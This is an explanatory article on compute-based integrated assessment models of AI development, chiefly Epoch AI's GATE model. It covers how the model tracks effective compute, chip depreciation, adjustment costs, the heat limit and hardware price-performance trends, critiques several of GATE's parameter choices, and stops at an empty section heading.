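# Compute-based integrated assessment models of AI development: how they track hardware and software efficiency

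## What the models are and the units they use

Compute-based integrated assessment models of AI are mathematical models of a loop in which spending on computing changes what AI systems can do, and those abilities change the economy that pays for the computing. "Compute" means computation treated as a resource. The models track one quantity, effective compute, which is the computation available to AI adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Modellers use its changes over time to work out how much human work AI can take over, how fast output grows and how much of the new output goes back into chips and research. The most fully documented example is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in March 2025.

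### The pattern from climate economics

Integrated assessment models come from climate economics. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, define an integrated assessment model as one that combines knowledge from two or more domains in a single framework. William Nordhaus began developing the original template, DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), around 1990. In the paper's journal version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) call DICE the most widely used climate model of its kind. The US and other governments use it to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the economic harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

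DICE works as follows. People and capital produce output. Production emits carbon dioxide, mostly in proportion to output. The gas accumulates in the atmosphere and traps heat, and the temperature rises after a delay. Warming then destroys a fraction of output, which Barrage and Nordhaus set at 0.003467 times the square of the temperature rise in degrees Celsius, or about 3.1% of output at 3 °C. The production equation ties the two halves together:

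Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. Ω is the fraction of output lost to warming, and Λ is the fraction that society spends on cutting emissions. Raising Λ lowers consumption now but raises it later by keeping Ω down. A solver searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that maximises total welfare, which is the value people get from consumption, summed over all generations with later ones discounted.

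Put AI in the place of the climate and the chain becomes:

spending → physical compute → effective compute → automated tasks → output → more spending

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) divides this chain into three modules. The AI development module turns investment into a stock of effective compute. The automation module uses that stock to calculate the share of labour tasks that AI can perform and the number of "digital workers" available for each task. The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, human workers and capital into output. A social planner (an imaginary single decision-maker, standard in growth economics) divides the output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to maximise the welfare of a representative household. In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI (2025) recommended reading the results as a qualitative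 description of the dynamics rather than as precise predictions.

GATE also resembles DICE in using one variable to represent a complex system. DICE uses the rise in average temperature to represent everything about the climate that affects output, and Barrage and Nordhaus accept that this leaves out some things, such as the effect of how fast the warming happens. GATE uses effective compute to represent everything about AI that affects which tasks a machine can do. But while warming reduces the output that causes it, AI raises the output that pays for it, so an error in one parameter can compound from year to year.

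Modellers in both fields have to calibrate, which means choosing parameters to match outside evidence instead of estimating them all together from one body of data. Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, explains that calibration becomes necessary once a model reaches a certain complexity, or when no relevant data exist. Standard statistical tests do not apply to the result, so Nordhaus looked at how DICE had changed over 25 years of revisions, and found that the economic parts had needed much larger corrections than the environmental parts. GATE has no comparable history of revisions yet, and nobody has observed the later stages of the process it describes.

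### Operations, training and inference

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is a count of operations, while FLOP/s and FLOP/year are rates. Writers on AI confuse the two often enough that each use is worth checking. For example, a footnote in the *GATE* paper defines FLOP as operations per second, though Epoch AI's documentation of the same model distinguishes the count from the rate correctly.

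Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for AI training when GATE came out, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year of nonstop use. At roughly $30,000 per chip, each dollar of hardware provides about 10¹⁸ FLOP/year. Large installations cost more per operation because they also need networking, cooling and power. GATE starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. About 1,600 H100s running at full speed would take a year to perform that many operations.

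Developers use compute in two phases, training and inference. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the parameters of a neural network, which can number in the trillions, until the network does well on its training data. Inference is running the trained system. A developer pays for training once and can then copy the parameters to any number of machines, but every use of the system requires more inference compute, so training is a fixed cost and inference is a variable one. In GATE, training compute mainly determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute mainly determines how many digital workers do them.

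### Why modellers start from compute

Forecasting AI from computing power goes back at least to the 1970s. The *GATE* paper recounts that Hans Moravec compared machine vision with the human visual cortex in 1976 and estimated that the cortex had 1.6 million times more processing power. Closing that gap would take a little over 20 doublings, or around 40 years if computing power doubled about every two years, as in Moore's law. Machine vision should therefore have caught up with human vision by about 2016. The paper calls this prediction remarkably accurate, but it is a single forecast picked out after the event. The calculation also leaves out algorithms, so it predicts only when there would be enough computing power to run the necessary software.

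Scaling laws support the idea better than Moravec's analogy with the brain because they come from measurements of actual training runs. A scaling law is a simple function that predicts an AI system's performance from a few broad properties, such as the number of parameters and the number of training examples. These properties also determine how much compute training needs, since it takes roughly six operations per parameter for each example. The paper credits Kaplan and colleagues (2020) with introducing scaling laws to machine learning, and cites Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) for a later version that seems hard to beat with smaller-scale changes of architecture.

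Scaling laws predict performance, which is not quite what an economic model needs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, an objective metric such as a language model's error in predicting the next word, from capability, the range of real problems the system can solve. Capability may appear abruptly even while performance improves smoothly. GATE needs the share of human work that a system can do, which is even further removed from performance than capability is, so it uses an assumed function to estimate that share. Its figure for the compute needed for full automation comes from an earlier study that reasoned partly from the human brain, so the model still relies in part on a comparison descended from Moravec's.

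Compute is also practical to model because, unlike the quality of training data, it has a unit and a market price. It has grown fast enough to be a plausible main cause of recent progress. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling about every six months since 2010 in the compute used for the largest training runs. They add that a large compute budget does not guarantee a powerful model, because training at that scale is a hard engineering problem that requires skilled people. Modellers who start from compute assume that developers with enough chips will also have the skilled people and data they need.

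### Effective compute and its price

Because algorithms improve, an operation performed today achieves more than the same operation did some years ago. Software efficiency, S, expresses this as an exchange rate: the number of FLOP of a base year that one FLOP is worth today. Effective compute is then physical compute multiplied by software efficiency,

C = Q × S

where Q is the physical stock in FLOP/year and C is in effective FLOP (eFLOP) per year. GATE's base year is 2025, so S starts at 1. If S later reaches 4, a data centre that performs 10²⁴ FLOP a year supplies 4 × 10²⁴ eFLOP a year without a single new chip. By this definition, Epoch AI notes, a developer should be indifferent between a doubling of S and a doubling of the computation.

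Multiplying compute by S relies on a substantial assumption, that every algorithmic advance has the same effect as adding hardware, and by the same factor for training runs of any size. Pilz and colleagues describe the process more generally, as two functions. Hardware price-performance converts an investment *i* into a compute budget, b = f_h(i), and algorithmic efficiency converts that budget into performance, p = f_a(b). They require only that both functions improve over time. GATE's S corresponds to the special case in which performance at time t equals F(S(t) × b), with F fixed. Real advances often don't fit this assumption, but without it, algorithmic progress could not be expressed as a single multiplier.

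The price of effective compute follows directly. Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of FLOP/year that one dollar of hardware provides. One effective FLOP per year therefore costs

1 / (H × S)

dollars. With GATE's starting values, H = 10¹⁸ and S = 1, the price is 10⁻¹⁸ dollars. This is the price of a capacity: the buyer pays once, and the chip performs its operations every year until it fails or becomes obsolete. It is also the price of new capacity only. A rise in S makes the chips already in the data centre more productive, and a rise in H does nothing for them.

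Image classification gives a historical example of how hardware and algorithmic progress combine. Pilz and colleagues report that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. They attribute the fall to two trends: the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for that accuracy halved every nine months. Over four years, the hardware trend cuts the cost by a factor of 4 and the algorithmic trend by about 40, or 160 together. This is reasonably close to the observed fall, although classifying images from one dataset is a much narrower task than the work of a whole economy.

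### Converting growth rates

Researchers report progress in H and S sometimes as a percentage per year, sometimes as a yearly factor, a doubling time or a number of orders of magnitude. Converting between them is easy once it is clear what the percentage means. GATE's equations use continuous growth rates. A quantity that grows at a constant continuous rate g follows

x(t) = x(0) × e^(g × t)

so it multiplies by e^g in a year and doubles in ln 2 / g years, or about 0.693 / g. A bank that pays 70% interest once a year turns $1 into $1.70. Growth at a continuous rate of 70% turns $1 into $2.01, because the gains themselves start growing at once. For rates of a few percent the difference hardly matters. For software efficiency it matters a good deal.

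| Quantity | Continuous rate per year | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency, H (GATE's starting rate) | 27.5% | 1.32 | 2.5 years | 0.12 |
| Software efficiency, S (GATE's starting rate) | 70% | 2.0 | 1.0 year | 0.30 |
| H × S | 97.5% | 2.65 | 8.5 months | 0.42 |
| A 16-month doubling, for comparison | 52% | 1.68 | 16 months | 0.23 |

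The third row is a sum because continuous rates add when the quantities multiply. At the starting rates, the price of an effective FLOP per year falls to 38% of its initial level in one year. This figure excludes any increase in spending on chips. The rates change later in a simulation as research budgets grow and further gains become harder to find.

The comparison row is there because the software doubling time in Epoch AI's documentation for GATE doesn't match the model's equation. The documentation equates the 27.5% hardware rate with a doubling time of around 2.5 years, which is correct for continuous growth. It equates the 70% software rate with a doubling time of 16 months, which is correct only if growth compounds once a year. The *GATE* paper uses both rates in the same continuous equation, where 70% means a doubling every year. GATE's solver does move in one-year steps, and a crude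 step of that length would multiply software efficiency by 1.70, close to the 16-month figure. But the same step would multiply hardware efficiency by 1.275, for a doubling time of almost 2.9 years, so neither way of compounding gives both documented doubling times. If the rates stayed constant for five years, software efficiency would rise 33-fold under the equation as written and 13-fold with a 16-month doubling time.

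## How spending becomes effective compute

A buyer pays 1 / (H × S) for one more effective FLOP per year. This price alone does not determine the world's total effective compute, because chips fail, fast expansion costs extra, and better algorithms change what old chips can do. To account for this, GATE tracks the physical stock of chips and multiplies it by software efficiency.

### The stock of chips

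The physical stock Q, in FLOP/year, grows as the planner buys chips and shrinks as they fail:

dQ/dt = I_q × H − δ × Q

I_q is the value of the chips bought each year at their ordinary price, H is hardware efficiency, and δ is the depreciation rate, 0.3 a year by default. Suppose the chip stock Q is 10²⁸ FLOP/year, GATE's starting value, and H is 10¹⁸ FLOP/year per dollar. Buying $5 billion of chips a year adds 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP/year of capacity annually, depreciation removes 3 × 10²⁷, and the stock grows at a rate of 20% a year.

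A constant δ means that a chip that has lasted four years is as likely to fail in the next year as a new one. About 74% of a batch survives one year, half survives 2.3 years, and 22% survives five.

The 30% comes from a single machine, Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* reports that Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) analysed Titan's 18,688 GPUs (graphics processors, the kind of chip that does most AI work). The GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, which implies a failure rate of 0.36 a year, slightly above the 0.3 in the model. Replacement GPUs fitted in 2017 lasted longer, "often beyond 3 years" according to the paper, although Titan's closure in 2019 left at most three years to observe them. Titan's original GPUs may have been unusually fragile, and one machine built in 2012 is weak evidence about later chips in data centres.

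The paper also justifies the high rate by obsolescence, which is a mistake if taken literally. A five-year-old chip that still runs performs as many operations as it did when new. Its resale value has fallen because new chips offer more per dollar, but the rise in H already accounts for that. Obsolescence reduces Q only when an operator unplugs a working chip because a newer chip would make better use of its electricity or floor space. The default value avoids this mistake because it is based only on failures.

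Chip lifetimes remain uncertain in newer data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips sold by the largest designers, doesn't subtract retired chips. According to its documentation, AI hardware lasts "several years", the exact figures are controversial, and many chips from 2023 or earlier are likely still in service.

For now, the depreciation rate makes little difference. If cumulative chip sales triple every year, a 30% annual failure rate leaves the working stock about 21% smaller than cumulative sales but doesn't change its growth rate. The depreciation rate becomes important once growth slows. To keep its stock constant, the world would have to replace 30% of it every year at GATE's rate, or 17% if chips lasted six years on average.

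### Software improves old chips, hardware only new ones

As long as the stock is far below the heat limit, effective compute is C = Q × S. When both factors change, the product rule gives

dC/dt = Q × dS/dt + S × dQ/dt

Putting the equation for chips in place of dQ/dt, and writing g_S for the growth rate of software efficiency, gives GATE's law of motion for effective compute:

dC/dt = g_S × C − δ × C + I_q × H × S

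It is easier to read after dividing by C:

growth rate of C = g_S − δ + (I_q × H) / Q

The last term is the number of new chips added each year as a share of the existing stock. With software growth of 0.7, depreciation of 0.3 and new chips worth 0.5 of the stock, effective compute grows at 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.9 a year, which means it multiplies by e^0.9, or about 2.5, every year. Without the software term, the same purchases would multiply it by only 1.2.

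This formula includes the growth rate of S but not that of H. H matters only through its level, and only for chips being bought now. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, wrote that this asymmetry is real for the industry and central to the economics of investment, and that, to his knowledge, nobody had modelled it before. The general distinction is an older one in economics, between "embodied" technical progress, which arrives only inside new equipment, and "disembodied" progress, which also improves the equipment already in place.

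So a doubling of S doubles effective compute at once, while the gain from a doubling of H arrives only as new chips do. How long this takes depends on how fast the stock is turning over. Let x be the share of the stock that buyers were adding each year before the improvement, and let their spending on chips continue along the same path in dollars. After t years, the stock is then

2 − e^(−x × t)

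times what it would otherwise have been. Half of the gain has arrived after 0.69 / x years. In a mature industry that only replaces its failures (x = 0.3), that takes 2.3 years. At x = 0.5 it takes 1.4 years, and if the stock is tripling every year (x of about 1.1) it takes under eight months. So the asymmetry is fairly weak during a boom, when most of the installed chips are recent anyway, and it gets stronger as growth slows.

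The software half is also an idealisation, because some software progress has to wait for new hardware too. Epoch AI describes 8-bit number formats as widely used for inference, and for training at the major developers, but an algorithm that exploits a short number format gains little on an old chip without circuits for it.

### The cost of expanding quickly

The calculation so far has let the planner buy any number of chips at the ordinary price. GATE adds an adjustment cost, an extra expense that rises steeply with the speed of expansion:

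I_Q = Q / (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × I_q × H / Q)^χ − 1)

I_Q is the total bill and I_q is the part of it that turns into chips. The exponent χ, 4 by default, controls how steeply costs rise. The timescale a, 2 years by default, controls how soon they start to. Dividing the bill by I_q, and again writing x for new chips as a share of the stock, gives the average price relative to the ordinary, frictionless one:

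I_Q / I_q = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

For a stock that adds 50% in a year, a × x is 1 and the ratio is (2⁴ − 1) / 4 = 3.75, so chips with an ordinary price of $1 billion cost $3.75 billion. The last chip costs (1 + a × x)^(χ − 1) times the ordinary price, which is more than the average chip costs.

| New chips per year, as a share of the stock | Average price (ordinary price = 1) | Price of the last chip | Share of spending that becomes chips |
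|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 43% |
| 50% | 3.75 | 8 | 27% |
| 100% | 10 | 27 | 10% |
| 110% | 11.8 | 33 | 8% |

In the 30% row, the planner is only replacing failed chips and the stock isn't growing, yet the chips cost 2.3 times the ordinary price because the formula penalises all purchases, not just growth. This is odd, because a real industry that sells the same number of chips every year has no new factories to build and no reason to charge a premium for haste.

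The adjustment cost also applies to better chips, because the formula measures expansion by the rate at which FLOP are added. Doubling the speed of each chip therefore raises the adjustment cost as much as doubling the number of chips. If a planner spends enough to add 50% to the stock each year, and H doubles while the total bill stays the same, additions rise to 68% of the stock rather than 100%, because adding capacity faster raises the adjustment cost. Software improvements don't enter the adjustment cost, so the formula makes the gap between hardware and software wider than the law of motion alone does.

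The parameter table in *GATE* describes these adjustment costs in a way that doesn't match the equation. For a quadratic case (χ = 2) with a one-year timescale, in which investment equals 100% of the current stock each year, the table puts the share lost at around 70%. If total spending equals the value of the stock, then ((1 + x)² − 1) / 2 = 1, where x is the chips added as a fraction of the stock. This gives x = √3 − 1, or 0.73. About 73% of the money therefore becomes chips and 27% is lost, so the 70% looks like the share that becomes chips. The 100% may have been meant to describe the chips added rather than the money spent, but then the chips cost 1.5 times their ordinary price and a third of the spending is lost, which doesn't give 70% either. With GATE's actual defaults, 63% of spending is lost when it equals the value of the stock.

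The evidence behind the two parameters is uneven. For the timescale, the paper cites VerWey (2021), who collected data on 635 projects to build semiconductor fabrication plants, or fabs, between 1990 and 2020. The average time from construction to production was between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region, so the paper uses a default of 2. But these figures measure a delay, and the formula requires a cost. Buyers may pay no premium if they order two years ahead, and may be unable to get chips at any price if they want them next month.

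The exponent is not based on data. The paper uses quadratic costs for ordinary capital, argues that the chip supply chain is harder to expand, and chooses 4 from a range of 3 to 5. Golub called GATE's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. He also asked for a rationale for the functional forms in the macroeconomic model, perhaps especially the adjustment costs on ordinary capital.

### The defaults against measured growth

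Since GATE came out, Epoch AI has published estimates of the installed stock, which can be used to test these defaults. It measures the stock in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the stock had tripled during that year. Growth then slowed a little, to 2.6-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* had projected 2.25-fold growth a year through 2027, based on annual growth of 1.35-fold in chip efficiency and 1.65-fold in chip production.

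Tripling in one year is a continuous growth rate of 110%. At that rate, the formula gives an average premium of almost 12, even without counting replacements for failed chips. (Treating the year as a single step, in which buyers add 200% of the initial stock, raises the premium to 39.) The slower growth of 2026 still implies a premium of about 9.

Buyers added roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which would cost about $420 billion at GATE's starting price. A premium of 12 raises this to $5 trillion, far more than buyers actually paid. The actual cost of the chips had risen to "tens of billions of dollars per quarter", according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and Epoch AI expected all capital spending on AI, including data centres, to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Even the mildest values in GATE's range, an exponent of 3 and a timescale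 of one year, give a premium of 2.5 and a cost of about $1 trillion for 2025.

Part of the problem is that GATE counts scarcity twice. It sets H from the price of an H100 during the boom, which already includes any premium buyers paid to get chips quickly, and the formula then adds its own premium. The default curve could still be right if an H100 would cost only about $2,700 in a market with no growth, but then H would have to start almost 12 times higher.

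When buyers bid up the price of scarce chips, the extra money becomes the seller's profit and can still be spent. In GATE, however, the adjustment cost disappears from the economy. A planner who cares about total consumption should count the higher chip price as a transfer and only the resources that disappear as a loss, so even clear evidence of high prices would not justify the full cost in the formula.

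Even with costs this far off, compute in GATE grows quickly at first because the starting stock is also very low. If the initial stock is the default runtime compute of 10²⁸ FLOP/year, it is worth $10 billion at H = 10¹⁸. The default starting investment is $200 billion a year, 20 times as much. Solving the cost equation for x gives additions of 128% of the stock a year, so only $13 billion of the $200 billion becomes chips. After depreciation, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 98%, or about 2.7-fold a year, which is close to what Epoch AI measured.

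Epoch AI's figures imply a stock of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP/year at the start of 2025, some 20 times GATE's value. The GATE paper cites two earlier estimates of similar size, 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹, but lowers them tenfold because much of the hardware could not realistically go to AI training. That discount seems too large to defend, since Epoch AI's database covers only dedicated AI chips. With the measured stock and the same $200 billion, the formula gives additions of 36% a year and net growth of 6%, in a year when the real stock tripled. GATE's starting growth rate therefore contains two large errors, one in the stock and one in the cost curve, that happen to cancel. The low stock is the less serious error because, at a growth rate of 98%, it delays the simulation by about three years, while the cost curve applies for the whole run.

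Expanding compute faster may still raise its price, but it is quite hard to estimate by how much from a period of steady growth. A constant growth rate implies a constant price premium, which doesn't show up in price trends. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year. Each dollar therefore bought about a third more computing power every year during a very fast expansion. This rules out a premium that was rising quickly, but it can't distinguish a small stable premium from a large one.

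The same study gives a reason to measure expansion in chips instead of FLOP. The number of chips in leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year, and performance per chip grew by the same factor. If only the number of chips strains the supply chain, the relevant growth rate is 47% a year, continuously compounded, and GATE's formula gives a premium of 3.5. That is well below 12 but still too much to add to a market price.

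### How supply responded to demand

Periods when growth or demand changed abruptly are more informative. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly 6-fold a year in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Sixfold growth would have been nearly impossible if every expansion had to wait two years for a new fab. One likely explanation is that AI chips were still a small part of semiconductor production, so chipmakers could shift capacity from other products. As AI's share of the industry grows, there is less capacity left to shift, so costs could rise more steeply than they have so far.

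*GATE* takes its timescale from fabs alone, though it names other parts of the supply chain that are hard to expand, including advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a finished chip. Manufacturers can sometimes raise output quickly, at least for one product. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were also faster. This jump probably depended heavily on investments made much earlier, so it doesn't show that the whole industry could do the same on short notice.

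Demand outran supply in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% and links the rise to the rapid growth of Anthropic and OpenAI. An adjustment cost should represent this kind of friction. Rental prices are an imperfect measure because they reflect demand for chips already installed as well as the cost of new ones, but a 30% rise is far smaller than a multiple of 9 or 12.

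GATE also leaves out the time between buying a chip and using it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two. If growth is steady, such a lag reduces the amount of usable compute but not its growth rate.

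Counting FLOP also misses some of what new hardware adds. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A model that calculates Q from peak operations per second must either attribute the difference to software or leave it out.

### The heat limit

The remaining constraint concerns a much larger industry. Computing turns electricity into heat, so GATE limits the amount of computing that the Earth can sustain. Usable compute is

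Q̃ = Q / (1 + Q / C_L)

where C_L is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP/year. When the stock is 1% of C_L, the world can use 99% of it. When the stock equals C_L, it can use half. No number of chips brings usable compute above C_L.

The full definition of effective compute is therefore C = Q̃ × S, and the law of motion derived earlier is an approximation for stocks far below the limit. Closer to the limit, each new chip adds only a fraction 1 / (1 + Q / C_L)² of its capacity, which is a quarter when Q equals C_L. Better algorithms still multiply all the usable compute, so software can keep raising C after new hardware no longer does.

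C_L is the product of an energy budget and an efficiency. *GATE* caps the energy used for computing at 1% of what the Earth radiates in a year, or 5 × 10²² joules, which is about 100 times the world's present energy use. The paper estimates the radiated energy from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet would have to warm by about 0.75 °C to radiate an extra 1%. For the efficiency, the paper uses an estimated upper limit for present chip technology, around 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Both the budget and the efficiency are very uncertain, and users can set C_L anywhere from 8.6 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹.

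The chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, 8.5 orders of magnitude below the default limit. If the stock tripled every year, it would reach the limit in about 18 years. Electricity supply would become a constraint much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that more than 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts, and whole data centres need about twice as much power as their chips. At 20 gigawatts, a year of computing takes around 6 × 10¹⁷ joules, so the heat limit allows about 80,000 times as much energy. GATE has no separate constraint for electricity supply, though the paper suggests adding one.

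The default also mixes number formats. The estimate of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule is for 4-bit numbers, whereas the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that GATE uses for an H100 is for 16-bit numbers. Elsewhere the paper converts the efficiency to 16 bits and gets 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. With that figure, C_L would be about 1.5 × 10³⁷ FLOP/year, and a stock that triples every year would reach it a little over two years earlier.

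## Hardware price-performance

Hardware efficiency, H, determines how much computing capacity each dollar spent on chips adds to the stock. GATE requires values for its 2025 level, its initial growth rate and its maximum. Plenty of data exist on the 2025 level and growth rate, but the estimates depend on how operations and price are defined. The only basis for the maximum is a calculation from physics, and GATE's version mixes two number formats, which raises the result about tenfold.

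### Fitting the trend

Researchers collect the release date, price and peak speed of many processors, taking the speeds from manufacturers' specification sheets. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of speed per dollar:

log₁₀(F / P) = a + b × t

F is the peak speed in FLOP/s, P is the price (usually adjusted for inflation) and t is the release date. The slope b is the growth of F/P in orders of magnitude per year, and the doubling time is 0.301 / b years. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) plots F/P for the GPUs on which developers trained major AI models.

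In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu applied the method for Epoch AI to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, drawn from two existing datasets. They excluded older GPUs partly because these were not built for general-purpose computing. Speed per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that appeared in well-known machine learning papers, and 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the machine learning figure was fast partly because laboratories had switched to better GPUs over time, rather than because GPUs themselves had improved that quickly. Their overall estimate was about 2.5 years. GATE's initial growth rate of 27.5% a year implies the same doubling time.

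Earlier estimates of the doubling time ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, and some used very few chips. "Huang's law", a claim by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, holds that GPUs become 25 times faster every five years, or double in speed every 1.1 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that this strongly overstated the trend in their data.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, focused on chips that AI researchers use. It covers 47 such chips released from 2010 on, with usable prices for 33. Their price-performance in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.1 years, compared with 2.5 years for general GPUs, although the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that the two rates could be the same.

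Both studies weight every model in the sample equally, so a GPU that sold few units counts as much as one that sold many. Epoch AI's newest estimate weights chips by sales instead. It covers 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and, for each quarter, divides the total performance sold by the total amount spent. It measures performance in bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. The average dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted line rises by 49% a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives that rate.

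| Sample | Number format | Growth per year | Doubling time in years (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 (2.2–2.7) |
| 57 of these, the best value in each month | 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 (2.5–3.5) |
| 26 of these, common in machine learning | 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 (1.5–3.1) |
| 91 of these, with 16-bit data | 16-bit | 35% | 2.3 (1.7–3.6) |
| 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 39% | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) |
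| AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | 49% | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) |
| GATE's starting rate | Not specified | 32% | 2.5 |

The 49% annual growth rate is equivalent to a continuous rate of 40%, well above GATE's 27.5%. Over five years, H would rise 7.3-fold at the higher rate, compared with 4-fold at GATE's.

Three years is a short period to fit a line to, though, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. A longer comparison gives some support to the fitted rate of 49%. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which also works out at 49% a year. But the P100 was Nvidia's last data-centre GPU without special circuits for multiplying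 matrices, so this comparison includes a large one-off gain from adding them.

### Where the gains come from

Smaller transistors are the oldest source of gains in price-performance. They let a manufacturer fit more circuits onto the same piece of silicon, and each circuit uses less energy. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the 36% annual growth in AI chips' 16-bit speed to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI. This growth is per chip, but the per-dollar trend is similar because speed has grown much faster than prices. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after adjusting for inflation, and is about 200 times as fast.

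Matrix units are the main specialisation. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A general processor does each multiplication and addition separately, and uses circuitry to fetch each instruction and store each intermediate result. A matrix unit (Nvidia calls its version a tensor core) multiplies small blocks of numbers with one instruction, so more of the chip can do arithmetic.

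Chips also gain from using shorter numbers. A 16-bit number takes up half the memory of a 32-bit one, and a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers needs far fewer transistors. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that, compared with their own ordinary 32-bit speed, chips were on average 5 times as fast when their matrix units used a slightly shortened version of 32-bit arithmetic, 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with 8-bit integers and 18 times with 4-bit integers. So most of the gain seems to come from matrix units, and each halving of the number length less than doubles the speed. The split is rough, because not every chip supports every format and designers optimise chips for the formats they expect customers to use.

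Each switch to a lower-precision number format gives a one-time gain. Developers can move from 32 bits to 16 only once, and only a few halvings remain below that. Hobbhahn and his co-authors equate the gain from the new formats with 3 to 9 years of ordinary progress in chip speed. Epoch AI found that past formats took three to four years to spread. If the switch to 16-bit matrix arithmetic brought a tenfold gain over ten years, it would add 0.10 orders of magnitude a year to the 0.14 in the 32-bit trend, cutting the doubling time from 2.1 years to about 1.2. This is close to Huang's law, so much of the disagreement between Huang and the 2022 study could be about whether to count the change of format.

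Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. In the 2023 study, memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory) doubled about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. At these rates, arithmetic speed grows 20-fold in ten years and bandwidth grows less than 6-fold. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, a chip must then perform about 3.6 times as many operations on each byte it loads. Developers also split large models across many chips, so the speed of the links between chips matters too. The H100's own links carry 900 gigabytes a second, seven times as much as the standard connection it would otherwise use.

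FLOP/s per dollar does not account for any of this. The best value in the 2023 dataset was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, at about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/year per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 at $30,000 offers half that, even in 16-bit arithmetic. AI developers still fill data centres with H100s, partly because many cheaper cards lack the fast connections or the reliability that a large cluster needs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new index from November 2026 that counts memory and communication as well as arithmetic. The earlier comparison of agentic inference with 8-bit computing capacity uses this index.

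### GATE's starting value and its alternatives

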